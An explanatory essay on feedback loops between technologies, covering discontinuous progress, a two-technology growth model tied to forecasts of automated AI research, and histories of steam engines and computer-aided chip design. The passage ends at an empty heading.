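# Feedback loops between technologies, discontinuous progress and AI forecasting

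## How two technologies can speed each other up

Engineers use computers to design the chips that go into the next computers. Better chips make better computers possible, and those computers make later chips easier to design. Two or more technologies form a *coupled loop* when progress in each speeds up progress in the others.

Historians and economists have described pairs of technologies that speed each other up for decades, and the subject has gained a wider audience since AI companies began to use AI in their own research. Many of these feedback loops don't lead to runaway progress. Whether one does depends on how strongly each technology helps the other, how long the help takes to arrive, and whether some part of the process fails to speed up.

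Langlois traces the history of the computer and chip industries in *Computers and Semiconductors* and finds that cheaper chips raised demand for computers, which in turn drove the cost of chips down further. Price-performance, the amount of useful work that one unit of money buys, rose enormously. ENIAC, an American computer from 1946, cost about $1.25 billion (in 1998 prices) for each million calculations it could do per second. By about 1998, a personal computer cost $8 for the same capacity. This fall in cost does not prove that there was a coupled loop, since chips might have become cheaper for reasons unrelated to computers. Proving that would require evidence that each technology helped the other.

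One technology can speed up another without being sped up in return. *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), a set of case studies by the AI forecasting group AI Impacts, reports that the land-speed record rose by 1.8 miles per hour a year before jet-propelled cars arrived and by 164 afterwards. Jet engines transformed record-breaking, but it is hard to see how the cars improved jet engines. A technology may also improve only itself. For example, a programmer can use today's compiler, the program that turns written code into machine instructions, to build a better one.

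A *general-purpose technology* is different from a coupled loop. The economists Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg coined the term for technologies that many industries use and improve, with computers as the standard example. A coupled loop needs only two technologies that help to improve each other. Langlois counts the planar process, which builds transistors up in layers on a flat surface, as a general-purpose technology because chipmakers came to use it for every sort of chip. It also belongs to a coupled loop only if the products that contain those chips help to improve the process.

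Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) remark in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that most technologies arguably have feedback of some sort. Finding a loop is therefore easier than working out how strong it is and how it has affected the pace of progress.

### Jumps, changes of pace and steady trends

A feedback loop between two technologies might appear on a chart of progress as a sudden jump, a lasting change in slope, or no visible change at all. People arguing about AI often switch between these possibilities without saying so.

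The step, or *discontinuity*, has the most careful definition. It is an abrupt advance far above the past trend, and its size is the number of years the same progress would have taken at the earlier rate, minus the years it actually took. AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* gives an invented example. A quantity stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by two units a year, and a new development now takes it to 800. At the old rate those 200 units would have taken 100 years, but they took only five, so the discontinuity is 95 years. AI Impacts records discontinuities of more than ten years and calls those of 100 years or more large. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* puts a 2007 step in computer chess at a bit over five years, which is too small to be recorded.

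Superconductors, materials that carry electric current without resistance when they are cold enough, are a real example of discontinuous progress. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in the maximum superconducting temperature* lists a record of 35 kelvin (degrees above absolute zero) in 1986. A new ceramic reached 93 kelvin the next year. The record had been rising by 0.41 kelvin a year, so the gain of 58 kelvin equaled about 141 years of progress at the earlier rate. Since it took only one year, it counts as a discontinuity of 140 years.

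The same discovery also brought a *change of pace*, a lasting rise in a technology's growth rate. After it, the record climbed by an average of 5.7 kelvin a year. Jumps and changes of pace can happen together, as they did here, or separately. Book production in Western Europe doubled every 104 years before the printing press and every 43 years soon after it. AI Impacts also finds large jumps in the book figures, but the data points are fifty or a hundred years apart, too far apart to distinguish a jump from a few decades of faster growth.

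It also takes time to confirm that the pace has changed. AI Impacts keeps the old trend as its best guess about the future after a single surprising data point, and starts a new trend only after two in a row.

A feedback loop can drive progress without being visible in the trend. *The Decline of Computers as a General Purpose Technology* (Thompson and Spanuth, 2021) describes a decades-long cycle in which processor sales and processor improvement fed each other. At its fastest during this cycle, performance improved by 48 per cent a year, which multiplies it by fifty in ten years. Constant growth at that rate is a straight line on a logarithmic chart, and the line doesn't show that a loop is behind it. The loop becomes visible only when it weakens. Between 2008 and 2013, improvement ran at 8 per cent a year, which only doubles performance in a decade.

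How large a jump appears depends on the trend it is compared with. AI Impacts estimates that the *Great Eastern*, a giant Victorian steamship, was about 400 years ahead of its time if ship sizes had been growing exponentially, but only 11 or 13 years ahead if they had been growing hyperbolically. In *hyperbolic growth*, the percentage growth rate keeps rising, and the formula reaches infinity at a finite date. A strong enough feedback loop between two technologies produces this kind of growth, and an analyst who assumes an exponential trend will then mistake acceleration for jumps.

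### A model with two technologies

A feedback loop can produce steady growth rather than acceleration, as a simple example in Forethought's *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (2025) shows. Suppose 200 units of input yield 20 units of output, and a tenth of the output is added to the input. Input then grows by 2 units, or 1 per cent. When input has later doubled to 400, and output has doubled to 40, input grows by 4 units, which is again 1 per cent. The growth rate rises only if output has more than doubled. With an output of 80, for example, input grows by 8 units, or 2 per cent.

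With two technologies the reasoning is the same, but each can make up for what the other lacks. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, a working paper of the US National Bureau of Economic Research, model a whole network of research fields in which progress in one raises the productivity of research in others. For two technologies the core of the model fits into two lines:

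g₁ = c₁ · A₂^(φ₁) · A₁^(−β₁)

g₂ = c₂ · A₁^(φ₂) · A₂^(−β₂)

A₁ and A₂ are the levels of the two technologies, for instance in calculations per second per dollar, and g₁ and g₂ are their annual growth rates in percent. The terms c₁ and c₂ represent all outside inputs, such as researchers and budgets, and stay fixed for now.

The betas measure *diminishing returns*, the tendency of a technology to need more research effort for further improvements as it advances. With β₁ = 1, doubling technology 1 halves the growth rate that the same effort can achieve, while with β₂ = 0.2, doubling technology 2 reduces its growth rate by only about 13 per cent.

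The phis stand for *spillovers*, the effect of progress in one technology on the rate of progress in another. φ₁ is the spillover from technology 2 to technology 1, and φ₂ is the spillover in the other direction. If φ₁ = 0.5, doubling technology 2 raises the growth rate of technology 1 by about 41 per cent.

Each of these exponents is an *elasticity*, the percentage by which an output changes when one input rises by one per cent and the others stay fixed.

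Each advance in a technology makes the next one harder, so without spillovers to offset this, progress in both technologies slows. This seems to be normal for an industry that develops on its own. Cunningham and colleagues cite earlier research finding that steady growth in fields from agriculture to semiconductors has required ever more research effort.

With the spillovers in place, a technology's own advance pulls its growth rate down while the other technology's advance pushes it up. Growth in technology 1 speeds up as long as φ₁g₂ is larger than β₁g₁. Growth in technology 2 speeds up as long as φ₂g₁ is larger than β₂g₂. Multiply the two inequalities together, and the growth rates cancel:

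φ₁ · φ₂ > β₁ · β₂

With positive betas, growth accelerates when the product of the spillovers exceeds the product of the betas. This can happen even if one technology has severe diminishing returns, as long as the other's are mild and the spillovers are large enough. A technology with a negative beta becomes easier to improve as it advances, so it could accelerate on its own.

In this example, the betas are 1 and 0.2, so their product is 0.2. The table compares two sizes of spillover. In its last column, technology 1 starts out growing at 10 per cent a year and technology 2 at a little over twice that rate. Under the equations, the ratio between the two growth rates moves towards this value for both sizes of spillover.

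| Each spillover | Product of spillovers | Product of betas | What happens to the growth rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.20 | They double in about 70 years |
| 0.4 | 0.16 | 0.20 | They halve in about 150 years |

A modest difference in the spillovers determines whether growth speeds up or slows down, yet for decades the two cases would be hard to tell apart. Davidson and colleagues call growth "explosive" whenever its rate keeps rising, even if it rises slowly. In the accelerating case above, the formula reaches infinity only after 140 years. No real technology can reach that point. As Forethought points out, returns fall as a system nears its physical limits, so a period of acceleration is always part of an S-shaped curve.

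Another way to express the condition is through *loop strength*, the product of the elasticities along all the links of a loop, which measures how much of an improvement comes back after one turn. Over the long run, a one per cent improvement in technology 2 raises the level of technology 1 by φ₁/β₁ per cent, and the return link works in the same way with φ₂/β₂. Spillovers of 0.5 give a strength of 0.5 × 2.5 = 1.25, so a one per cent improvement comes back as 1.25 per cent and each turn adds more than the one before. Spillovers of 0.4 give 0.4 × 2 = 0.8, so each turn adds less. Cunningham and colleagues extend the idea to loops with any number of links. A strength above one produces *self-sustaining acceleration*, in which the growth rate rises even without growth in outside inputs such as human researchers. Below one, growth fades if those inputs stay fixed. Steady exponential growth requires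 a strength of exactly one, which would be a remarkable coincidence.

Steady exponential trends are nonetheless common, and the usual explanation is that the outside inputs grow. Suppose that more researchers and money raise c₁ and c₂ by 1 per cent a year. Without spillovers, the two technologies would settle at growth rates of 1 and 5 per cent. With spillovers of 0.4, they would settle at 15 and 35 per cent. Spillovers can thus make progress many times faster even when, as here, they are too weak to sustain acceleration on their own. Because the growth rates climb for centuries before levelling off, such a loop can look like one that does sustain its own acceleration. But if the supply of researchers and money stopped growing, progress in the weaker loop would slow down.

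### When sales pay for research

In the model so far, one technology helps the other directly, as a tool or as a source of ideas. Davidson and colleagues call this a technological feedback loop. They also describe an economic feedback loop, in which higher output finances further research. Two technologies can form an economic loop through sales. Customers buy computers, computer makers buy chips, and chipmakers spend part of the proceeds on developing better chips, which make the next computers more attractive to customers. This loop can work even if nobody uses a computer to design anything.

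In Langlois's account, the American military was the first important buyer of transistors and integrated circuits, and a valuable one, because it insisted on reliability and cared little about price. This support came from outside the computer industry, but computer makers gradually took over, and by the mid-1970s the government bought less than a tenth of the chip industry's output. From then on, computing largely paid for its own components. Such a cycle can raise large sums. According to Thompson and Spanuth, Intel alone spent 183 billion dollars in a decade on research and new factories.

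Money can push a loop over the threshold when technical help falls short. In the earlier example, both spillovers were 0.4, and their product of 0.16 was below the required 0.2. Suppose that a one per cent improvement in technology 2 raises its sales by 0.5 per cent, that technology 1's research budget rises by the same percentage as those sales, and that each one per cent increase in the budget adds 0.4 per cent to technology 1's growth rate. The money then adds 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 to the spillover that technology 1 receives, raising it to 0.6. The product of the spillovers becomes 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24, so growth accelerates. This is why Davidson and colleagues look at the combined strength of technological and economic loops, which an analyst who measures only the technical help may underestimate.

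An economic loop can also run backwards, because research that depends on growing sales is at risk when sales stop growing. Thompson and Spanuth argue that this happened to general-purpose processors. As improvement slowed, customers had less reason to buy. People who had replaced their PCs every four years began to wait five or six, and American smartphone owners went from upgrading every 23 months in 2014 to every 31 months in 2018. The fixed costs of making the most advanced chips rose by about 13 per cent a year, while the market grew by 5 per cent. The number of companies with a leading-edge factory fell from 25 to four in little more than a decade. They consider it "very plausible" that costs caused this consolidation, but the evidence doesn't support a much stronger claim, since physical limits were slowing the chips at the same time.

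### Lags and bottlenecks

The equations above treat every effect as immediate, but in practice there is a *lag* between an improvement in one technology and its effect on the other. An office that replaces its PCs every five years doesn't benefit from a faster processor until the next replacement. Economic loops tend to have longer lags than technological ones, because someone has to sell the product, collect the revenue and build something with it before research can benefit. Cunningham and colleagues leave economic loops out of their main estimate for AI, partly because they expect the larger ones to be slower.

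A fixed lag leaves the threshold for acceleration unchanged, but it keeps the formula from reaching infinity at a finite date, because technology 1 can respond only to the level technology 2 had reached some time earlier. With a loop strength of 1.25, once growth is fast enough for the lag to be the main limit, the growth rate rises by about a quarter with each full turn of the loop. It therefore doubles roughly every three decades if a turn takes ten years, and about every year and a half if a turn takes six months. Two loops of equal strength may thus differ greatly in practical importance.

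A *bottleneck* is an input or step that does not speed up and so limits the whole loop. If a research task has two steps of equal length and a new tool makes one of them ten times faster, the whole task goes only about 1.8 times faster, and no further improvement in the tool can bring the gain to more than two. A one per cent improvement in the tool at first speeds up the task by about 0.5 per cent, an elasticity of 0.5, but after the tenfold gain it adds only about 0.09 per cent. The tool's improvement has therefore weakened the link between the tool and the task. Because loop strength is the product of the elasticities of its links, one weak link is enough to bring it below one.

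Cunningham and colleagues expect this pattern in AI and call it a "growth spurt", in which the condition for acceleration holds for a while and then lapses unless someone speeds up the slow step as well. Acceleration also ends when a technology has little room left to improve. Software that already runs at half of its maximum possible efficiency can double it only once more, however good the tools become. Davidson and colleagues are less worried about bottlenecks, at least for AI, and find that acceleration continues despite them if automation spreads to new tasks fast enough. Both groups accept that a fixed slow step would end the acceleration, but how long such steps stay slow is still an open question.

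In the early history of computing, one bottleneck gave way and another took its place. In the 1950s, engineers who wanted more complex electronics had to connect hundreds of separate transistors, and a single bad joint could disable a whole system. By 1961 Robert Noyce at Fairchild and Jack Kilby at Texas Instruments had built prototypes of the integrated circuit, which eased the wiring problem by putting an entire circuit on one piece of silicon. A few years later, software was the bottleneck. IBM was selling several families of computers that could not run each other's programs, and by one estimate that Langlois quotes, software's share of the value of a computer system had grown from 8 per cent in the early days to around 40.

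## Steam engines, coal and precise metalworking

In eighteenth-century Britain, steam engines pumped water out of coal mines, which let miners dig coal that fuelled the engines. Metalworkers made the engines' cylinders and boilers, and later used engines to blow air into their furnaces and drive their machines. These links formed a coupled loop, but some were much stronger than others, and metalworkers' use of engines took more than half a century to become important.

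### Coal mines and the first engines

By the late 1600s, flooding kept British miners from reaching deep deposits. The steam pump that Thomas Savery patented in 1698 was of little use to them because it needed high-pressure steam to push water up any distance. Metalworkers could not yet make boilers that held such pressure safely.

Thomas Newcomen, an ironmonger, avoided the problem in 1712 with an engine that used steam at atmospheric pressure. Steam filled a cylinder below a piston, and a jet of cold water condensed it, leaving a partial vacuum. The atmosphere then pushed the piston down, which pulled down one end of a rocking beam and lifted the pump rods at the other. No workshop could bore a cylinder that fitted the piston tightly, so Newcomen sealed the gap with a leather disc and a layer of water.

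The Newcomen engine turned less than 1 per cent of the coal's energy into work. Collieries could afford this because their coal was cheap, but in Cornwall, where copper and tin mines had to bring in coal by sea, the cost of fuel limited the engine's use. Between 1775 and 1800, counties with expensive coal still gained about six fewer Newcomen engines than similar counties with cheap coal.

Coal mines depended on the engine too, though not all to the same degree. Miners in Saxony and Slovakia had used water-powered pumps since the sixteenth century, and by 1600 such pumps could drain mines 700 or 800 feet deep. The historian Graham Hollister-Short argued that British mining was a century or more behind in this technique, which suggests it could have caught up without steam. J. R. Harris replied that at many British mines the water and the ore were in the wrong places for such pumps.

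Steam engines maintained the supply of cheap coal. Coal mining in turn improved the engines, mainly by providing customers, since a larger supply of coal does not by itself make engines better. By 1733, Britain had about a hundred Newcomen engines and a group of specialists who knew how to build them.

### A cylinder for Watt's engine

Newcomen's engine wasted fuel because it cooled and reheated the cylinder on every stroke. In 1765 James Watt, an instrument maker at the University of Glasgow, thought of condensing the steam in a separate vessel so that the cylinder could stay hot. In Watt's design, steam rather than the atmosphere pushed the piston down. Newcomen's engine had used a layer of water to seal the piston, but in Watt's cylinder the water would evaporate and carry heat away, so the piston had to fit much more closely.

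Watt's first full-size engines started work only in 1776. By then the ironmaster John Wilkinson had built a boring machine that held its cutting bar at both ends, so the bar ran straight through the cylinder instead of following the flaws in the casting. Inaccurate cylinders and the bankruptcy of Watt's first backer in 1773 both contributed to the eleven-year wait.

The economist F. M. Scherer concluded that Watt's engine would have had moderate success without Wilkinson's machine, but less than it actually had. Many accounts treat the machine as indispensable, but Scherer pointed out that a few Watt engines ran without Wilkinson's cylinders and that Watt could have kept the water seal and accepted some loss of heat. Someone else might also have solved the problem, since the engineer John Smeaton had designed an improved boring mill for the Carron ironworks in Scotland in 1769.

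### From engines back to metalworking

One of the first Watt engines, in 1776, blew air into a furnace at Wilkinson's own ironworks. In this case the loop closed in about two years. Other ironworks then adopted Watt engines too. Between 1775 and 1800, a county with three more blast furnaces than an otherwise similar one typically gained one more Watt engine.

In 1800, though, steam was not yet important to most workshops, and without it most metalworkers would have carried on using waterwheels. *Steam as a General Purpose Technology* (Crafts, 2003) reports that British industry had 35,000 horsepower of steam power that year and 120,000 of water power. Steam matched water power only in 1830, at 160,000 horsepower each, and supplied about 90 per cent of the total by 1870.

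The return link grew stronger around 1840, when James Nasmyth invented a steam-powered hammer for large forgings and William Fairbairn introduced a machine for riveting boiler plates. In 1844 Fairbairn and a partner patented the Lancashire boiler, which could withstand up to 300 pounds per square inch, while earlier Cornish boilers tended to fail at around 50. The new boiler differed mainly in shape, with two small flues instead of one large one, so better tools can explain only part of the gain.

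Metalworking also improved for reasons unrelated to steam. Foundry workers had learned to cast and bore cylinders by making cannon. Rosenberg's *Technological Change in the Machine Tool Industry, 1840–1910* (1963) examines how such skills pass from one product to another. Makers of guns, sewing machines and bicycles sell different products but need many of the same operations, such as drilling, milling and grinding. Rosenberg called this *technological convergence*. It allowed a maker of machine tools (powered machines that cut and shape metal) who had solved a problem for one customer to sell the solution to others. In the early 1860s, Joseph Brown of the American firm Brown & Sharpe designed a milling machine for a musket maker that needed to cut the spiral grooves in drills. Makers of sewing machines and locomotives soon bought it too.

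Bresnahan (2019), in *Technological change in ICT*, emphasizes another of Rosenberg's ideas, that toolmakers learn collectively and build up a shared pool of knowledge. Steam engines benefited from this pool and added to it. But because so many other industries contributed, metalworking would probably have kept improving without steam, though it is hard to say how much more slowly. Thomson (2010), in *Understanding Machine Tool Development in the United States*, points out that the development of machine tools can look quite different to economic historians, who often study whole industries and count patents, than to business historians, who read company records.

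### Work per bushel of coal

Engineers measured an engine's fuel efficiency by its *duty*, the number of pounds of water it could raise by one foot on one bushel of coal. There are no good averages for the first half-century, when builders mostly made engines larger and cheaper, for instance by replacing brass cylinders with cast-iron ones. In 1769 Smeaton assessed fifteen engines around Newcastle, and William Pole's *A Treatise on the Cornish Pumping Engine* (1844) gives their average duty as 5.59 million. In 1772 Smeaton reached 9.45 million with an improved Newcomen engine. The first Watt engines had a duty of about 18 million, and Pole reports an average of 19.57 million for seventeen Watt engines in Cornwall in 1793.

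| Period | Average duty (millions) | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1769 to 1793 | 5.6 to 19.6 | 5.4% |
| 1793 to 1821 | 19.6 to 28 | 1.3% |
| 1821 to about 1844 | 28 to 50 | 2.6% |
| After the 1850s | Slow decline, then little change | Zero or below |

The first row compares engines in different places. A bushel of the Welsh coal that Cornish mines burned weighed about 94 pounds and a bushel of Newcastle coal only 84, which accounts for about half a percentage point of the 5.4 per cent. The result is similar within Cornwall, where Pole puts the duty of the old engines, without Smeaton's improvements, at 7.04 million, so Watt's engines nearly trebled it.

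Watt's patent helps explain the slow growth after 1793. It ran until 1800 and in practice covered any engine with a separate condenser. When the Cornish engineer Jonathan Hornblower built a two-cylinder engine about as efficient as Watt's, Watt and his business partner Matthew Boulton used the patent to obstruct it. Watt also opposed high-pressure steam for fear of explosions.

Progress resumed only some years after the patent expired. Cornish mine owners no longer had to pay Boulton and Watt a third of the value of the coal their engines saved, and they let the engines deteriorate. In 1811 three engines at the Dolcoath mine had duties of only 13, 8 and 8 million. That year a group of mine managers began to publish monthly reports on the design and performance of every participating engine. By 1827 the duties of the same three engines ranged from nearly 30 million to 45 million.

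Alessandro Nuvolari calls this "collective invention" and credits it with a sustained flow of improvements. Investors usually owned shares in several mines, so they gained when every engine improved. In 1812 Richard Trevithick built a high-pressure engine that cut off the steam early in the stroke and let it expand. He left others free to copy it. By the early 1840s the best Cornish engines had passed 100 million. Tests at the time found that the reports overstated the weight of water raised by roughly 4 to 14 per cent, too little to explain gains of this size. Kitsikopoulos (2023), in *The Evolution of Cornish Duties and the Expansion of the Engineering Industry*, also considers the reports a good source.

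These advances stayed in Cornwall for a long time. *Technical choice, innovation, and British steam engineering, 1800–50* (Nuvolari and Verspagen, 2009) describes how engineers elsewhere discussed the high-pressure engine at once, yet Lancashire went on using Watt's low-pressure design. Coal was cheap in Lancashire, so saving it was worth less. Cotton spinning also needed smooth motion, whereas the Cornish engine saved the most fuel with a jerky stroke that suited only pumps. For a typical Lancashire mill, a horsepower of steam cost £20.40 a year in both 1800 and 1830. Efficient pumps in Cornish mines did not help workshops in Manchester, so the feedback loop stayed weak for decades.

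### How much steam added to British growth

Crafts estimated steam's effect on the whole economy using *growth accounting*, which divides growth in output per worker among its sources. Steam contributes in two ways, one of which is by giving each worker more steam power to work with. To measure this contribution, Crafts multiplied the growth rate of steam horsepower per worker by steam engines' share of national income. From 1870 to 1910 this was 3.9 per cent a year times 2.2 per cent, or about 0.09 percentage points of growth a year.

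The other contribution comes from engines that cost less to run. In the same forty years, the annual cost of a horsepower fell from £7.90 to £4.00 in constant prices. Across 9.66 million horsepower, this saved nearly £38 million, or 1.84 per cent of GDP. Spread over forty years, the saving adds 0.05 percentage points a year, bringing the total to 0.14.

Crafts made separate estimates for railways, and Crafts (2004), in the journal version of *Steam as a general purpose technology*, added steamships.

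| Period | Stationary engines | Railways | Steamships | Total (percentage points a year) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1760–1800 | 0.01 | – | – | 0.01 |
| 1800–1830 | 0.02 | – | – | 0.02 |
| 1830–1850 | 0.04 | 0.16 | – | 0.20 |
| 1850–1870 | 0.12 | 0.26 | 0.03 | 0.41 |
| 1870–1910 | 0.14 | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.31 |

On these figures, steam raised output per worker by about 1 per cent in the seventy years before 1830, and by about 8 per cent in the twenty years after 1850. Steam's contribution to productivity growth peaked roughly a century after Watt's invention. This contradicts an older view, associated with the economist W. W. Rostow, that Watt's engine was central to a British "take-off" between 1783 and 1802.

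The method leaves out spillovers, which is its main weakness for studying coupled loops. If steam engines helped metalworkers improve their techniques, the gain shows up as progress in metalworking, not as a contribution from steam. Crafts argues that such spillovers were negligible before 1850, partly because inventors developed all the major advances in textile machinery for other kinds of power. The spillovers may have been larger afterwards. The American Corliss engine, which ran very evenly and reached Britain in 1861, made it easier to concentrate manufacturing in large centres. Counting these spillovers would increase steam's total contribution and shift more of it to the late nineteenth century.

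Steam may have had an effect earlier than these estimates indicate, because they measure only how much steam power grew and fell in price from 1760 on. They leave out whatever Newcomen's engines had already done for coal mining. They also don't show what would have happened to Britain without steam. The historian E. A. Wrigley argues that coal made lasting growth possible by freeing the economy from the limits of muscle, wind and water. That could be true even if steam added very little before 1830, because those limits would matter only once the economy came close to them.

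### The strength and speed of the loop

A rough calculation suggests that the loop was weak. In 1800 steam supplied about a fifth of industrial power. If power made up a tenth of metalworkers' costs, steam that was 10 per cent cheaper would have made metal goods only 0.2 per cent cheaper, an elasticity of 0.02. Using steam's share of power in 1870 raises the elasticity to only 0.09. Even if engine makers had passed on every saving, the loop strength would have been far below one, the level needed for self-sustaining acceleration. The calculation ignores tools such as the steam hammer, which did work that workshops driven by waterwheels could not easily match. But these other effects would have had to be about ten times as large as the savings on power to bring the loop strength up to one.

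The lag varied widely. Wilkinson's machine improved Watt's engine within about two years, but mills did not widely use high-pressure steam until some seventy years after that machine. Most of the delay came from the slow adoption of steam outside mining.

Fuel efficiency did jump once, when the best duty rose from 9.45 million in 1772 to about 18 million by the late 1770s. That gain took about six years. At 3 per cent a year, the average rate from 1769 to 1844, it would have taken 22. By AI Impacts' definition this is a discontinuity of roughly 16 years, or more if, as seems likely, duty had risen more slowly before 1769. The loop explains only part of the gain, because the largest saving came from the separate condenser, which Watt had conceived nine years before Wilkinson's machine.

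According to Crafts, the real cost of steam power hardly fell between 1800 and 1830, then fell by 1.2 per cent a year until 1850 and 3.5 per cent a year until 1870. From 1870 to 1910 the fall slowed to 1.7 per cent a year. A strengthening loop could produce the acceleration before 1870, and by then steam drove much of the metalworking industry. But engineers were also finally adopting high-pressure steam outside Cornwall, and after 1850 a new theory of heat explained why it saved fuel.

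In Cornwall, progress had stopped earlier. Engineers there tried out new designs when mines ordered new engines, and after the 1850s a mining recession meant fewer orders.

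## Computers and the chips they helped to design

Chip designers began using computers within a few years of the first integrated circuits, whereas British metalworkers took decades to adopt steam power. By 1966, according to the Computer History Museum's *Computer Aided Design Tools Developed for ICs*, IBM engineers were entering circuit designs on graphical displays and using computers to check them for errors and automatically convert them into patterns for manufacturing. Better chips then gave the designers better computers. This feedback loop ran for decades, yet the number of transistors on a chip grew at a nearly constant rate.

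### Why chips outgrew hand design

A chipmaker prints a circuit onto silicon in layers, shining light through a patterned plate, the *mask*, for each layer. Engineers first have to decide what the circuit should do, which transistors will do it, and where every transistor and wire goes. Around 1970, they did most of this with pencil and paper. Draftsmen then worked at drafting tables and cut the mask patterns out of rubylith, a red plastic film, according to Electronic Design's *From CAD To CAE To EDA, Design Tools Have Wrestled With Complexity* (2002).

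*Moore's law* is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Gordon Moore, later a co-founder of Intel, described the trend in 1965 and already worried that designers might not keep up. According to Intel's own figures in *Coping with the Complexity of Microprocessor Design at Intel* (Gelsinger, Kirkpatrick and colleagues, 2016), the company's first microprocessor had 2,300 transistors in 1971, the 8086 had 29,000 in 1978, and the Pentium had 3.1 million in 1993.

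In *VLSI Design Methodology*, the Intel engineer Lattin (1979) estimated how long it would take to design larger chips with the old methods. One person could draw, check and correct only five to ten transistors a day, and that rate had been falling as chips became more complex. A chip with 100,000 transistors, which Lattin expected by 1982, would take 60 person-years to lay out and another 60 to debug.

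Lattin's remedy was for processor designers to copy more of what they drew, as memory chip designers do when they draw one cell and copy it thousands of times. Intel's 8080 had 1.1 transistors for each one drawn, and the 8086 had 4.4. Lattin thought a ratio of 10 to 20 was possible, which would cut the layout work from 60 person-years to five. Most of that saving would come from organizing the design better, not from faster computers.

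### The work that computers took over

Engineers cannot rewire a finished chip, so they need to predict how it will behave. SPICE, a circuit simulator from the University of California, Berkeley, began as a class project in 1969, according to IEEE's *SPICE*. Its developers described it in a 1973 report. SPICE sets up equations for the voltages and currents at every junction in a circuit and solves them for each short time step. This is accurate but slow, and Intel's version could handle only a few hundred transistors.

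To test a whole processor, engineers needed a coarser model that ignored exact voltages. In 1978 an Intel team wrote a program that imitated the logic of a new arithmetic chip, working backwards from the finished circuit diagrams. For the 80286 processor, released in 1982, engineers wrote the model first and derived the circuit from it by hand.

Software for layout developed in a similar order. Computers first stored the shapes on the masks, which had become too complicated to keep on paper, and checked them for mistakes. Programs that drew the shapes came later. Gelsinger and colleagues observe that this order was typical, because checking was usually the most painful part of the work.

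Carver Mead and Lynn Conway made layout simpler with their textbook *Introduction to VLSI Systems* (1980). Every factory had its own *design rules*, the minimum widths and gaps it could print reliably. Mead and Conway reduced these to a short list in multiples of one length, called lambda. For example, a transistor's gate had to be at least two lambda wide. When a factory learned to print finer details, lambda shrank and designers could often reuse the same drawing. People who knew little about a factory could now design chips for it. The book also inspired Intel to simulate the 80286 one clock tick at a time, so that logic designers could leave timing to circuit designers.

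The next step was *logic synthesis*. An engineer uses something like a programming language to describe what a circuit should do, and software works out a network of logic gates that does it. Intel began using synthesis methods from Berkeley on the 386 processor of 1985. Another Berkeley program then arranged the gates by *simulated annealing*, moving them around at random and keeping the changes that improved the layout. Early on, it also accepted some changes that made the layout worse, which stopped it from settling too soon on a mediocre arrangement.

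For the 486 of 1989, Intel had software that could turn a description of the chip's control logic into a finished layout. The 486 had 1.2 million transistors, more than four times as many as the 386, and a design team of just over 100. At Lattin's rate of ten transistors a day, drawing each one separately would have taken nearly 500 person-years. The software saved less than that, because the chip's memory repeated a single cell and engineers still laid out the data-handling circuits by hand.

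Chipmakers also used computers to correct the masks. By the 2000s, they were printing details smaller than the wavelength of the light they used. Light spreads as it passes through such small openings, so a sharp rectangle on the mask comes out rounded and too short on the silicon. Software simulates this blurring and distorts the mask in advance to offset it. It may also add lines that are too thin to print but sharpen the shapes next to them. Unlike most design software, which helped engineers use the transistors that factories could make, mask correction helped factories make smaller ones. ITRS's *International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors 2009 Edition Design* (2009), part of a plan drawn up by chipmakers and their suppliers, warns against overcorrection because complicated masks are expensive.

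### Faster computers for the next design

Design software needed a lot of computing power. Simulated annealing finds better layouts the longer it runs, and Intel ran it on a large IBM mainframe for the 386. *Using CAD Tools in the Design of CRISP* describes a 1980s processor with 172,163 transistors. Its designers ran into limits on file size and total computing time.

Chips soon eased the shortage. Late in the 486 project, Intel moved its design work from mainframes to workstations. Its engineers were keen to design the 486 on 386 machines and the Pentium on 486 machines. The three chips came out at four-year intervals, so each cycle of the feedback loop took about four years. Intel also linked its workstations around the world so that engineers at one site could run tests on machines idle overnight at another. Gelsinger and colleagues credit the growth in computing power with a "very significant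 productivity gain" since the 1990s.

Designing the new chips used up much of that gain. The work of simulating a processor to test its logic grows faster than the processor itself, and these simulations still took up over 80 per cent of Intel's design computing. Doubling the speed of the computers therefore did not halve the time needed for the next, larger design. Some of the improvement also had little to do with computer speed. During the Pentium project, layout designers tripled their output within weeks after basic training and a few new tools.

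### Output per designer

The 2009 roadmap includes the research firm Gartner's estimates of how many logic gates an engineer could design in a year. A gate is a small circuit of about four transistors.

| Year | Gates per designer per year | Main change since the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| 1990 | 4,000 | – |
| 1995 | 9,090 | Automated layout; one engineer handles a whole block |
| 1997 | 40,000 | Reuse of small blocks |
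| 2001 | 91,000 | Reuse of larger blocks; integrated design software |
| 2005 | 200,000 | Better checking tools and more abstract models |
| 2007 | 600,000 | Reuse of very large blocks |
| 2009 | 1,200,000 | Many identical processor cores on a chip |

Output per designer rose 300-fold in the 19 years from 1990 to 2009, or about 35 per cent a year. (The roadmap's text gives 39.6 per cent, which doesn't match its table.) Over the same period, doubling every two years would multiply the number of transistors on a chip by about 720. Designing a chip that kept up with Moore's law would therefore have taken about 2.4 times as many designers in 2009 as in 1990.

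Reusing blocks from earlier designs multiplied output by about 18, and all the other changes together multiplied it by about 16. Software made reuse practical, but much of the saving came from not doing the same work twice. The absolute numbers are also uncertain. A Japanese working group estimated that designers could produce 360,000 gates of new logic a year in 1999, over six times Gartner's figure for that year.

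ITRS calculates that designing the hardware of a typical chip for a portable device cost $15.7 million in 2009, and would have cost about $1.8 billion without the advances in design technology since 1993. Two years later, ITRS's *International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors 2011 Edition Design* (2011) put the two figures at $25.7 million and $7.708 billion. Without these advances, companies would have made simpler chips rather than spend billions on design, so the actual benefit was much smaller than the difference between these costs.

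In 1997 the research consortium SEMATECH warned that chip manufacturing capability was growing by about 40 per cent a year and design productivity by only 20 per cent. At those rates, the gap would widen almost fivefold in a decade. But Foster (2013), in *Why the design productivity gap never happened*, notes that the industry never felt the effects. Semiconductor Engineering's *Productivity Keeping Pace With Complexity* likewise reports that, in a 2020 survey, designs had grown while team sizes stayed about the same.

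Designing hardware was no longer the main expense by then. In the 2009 estimate, the software for the portable chip cost $29.6 million to develop, almost twice as much as the hardware design.

### The research behind Moore's law

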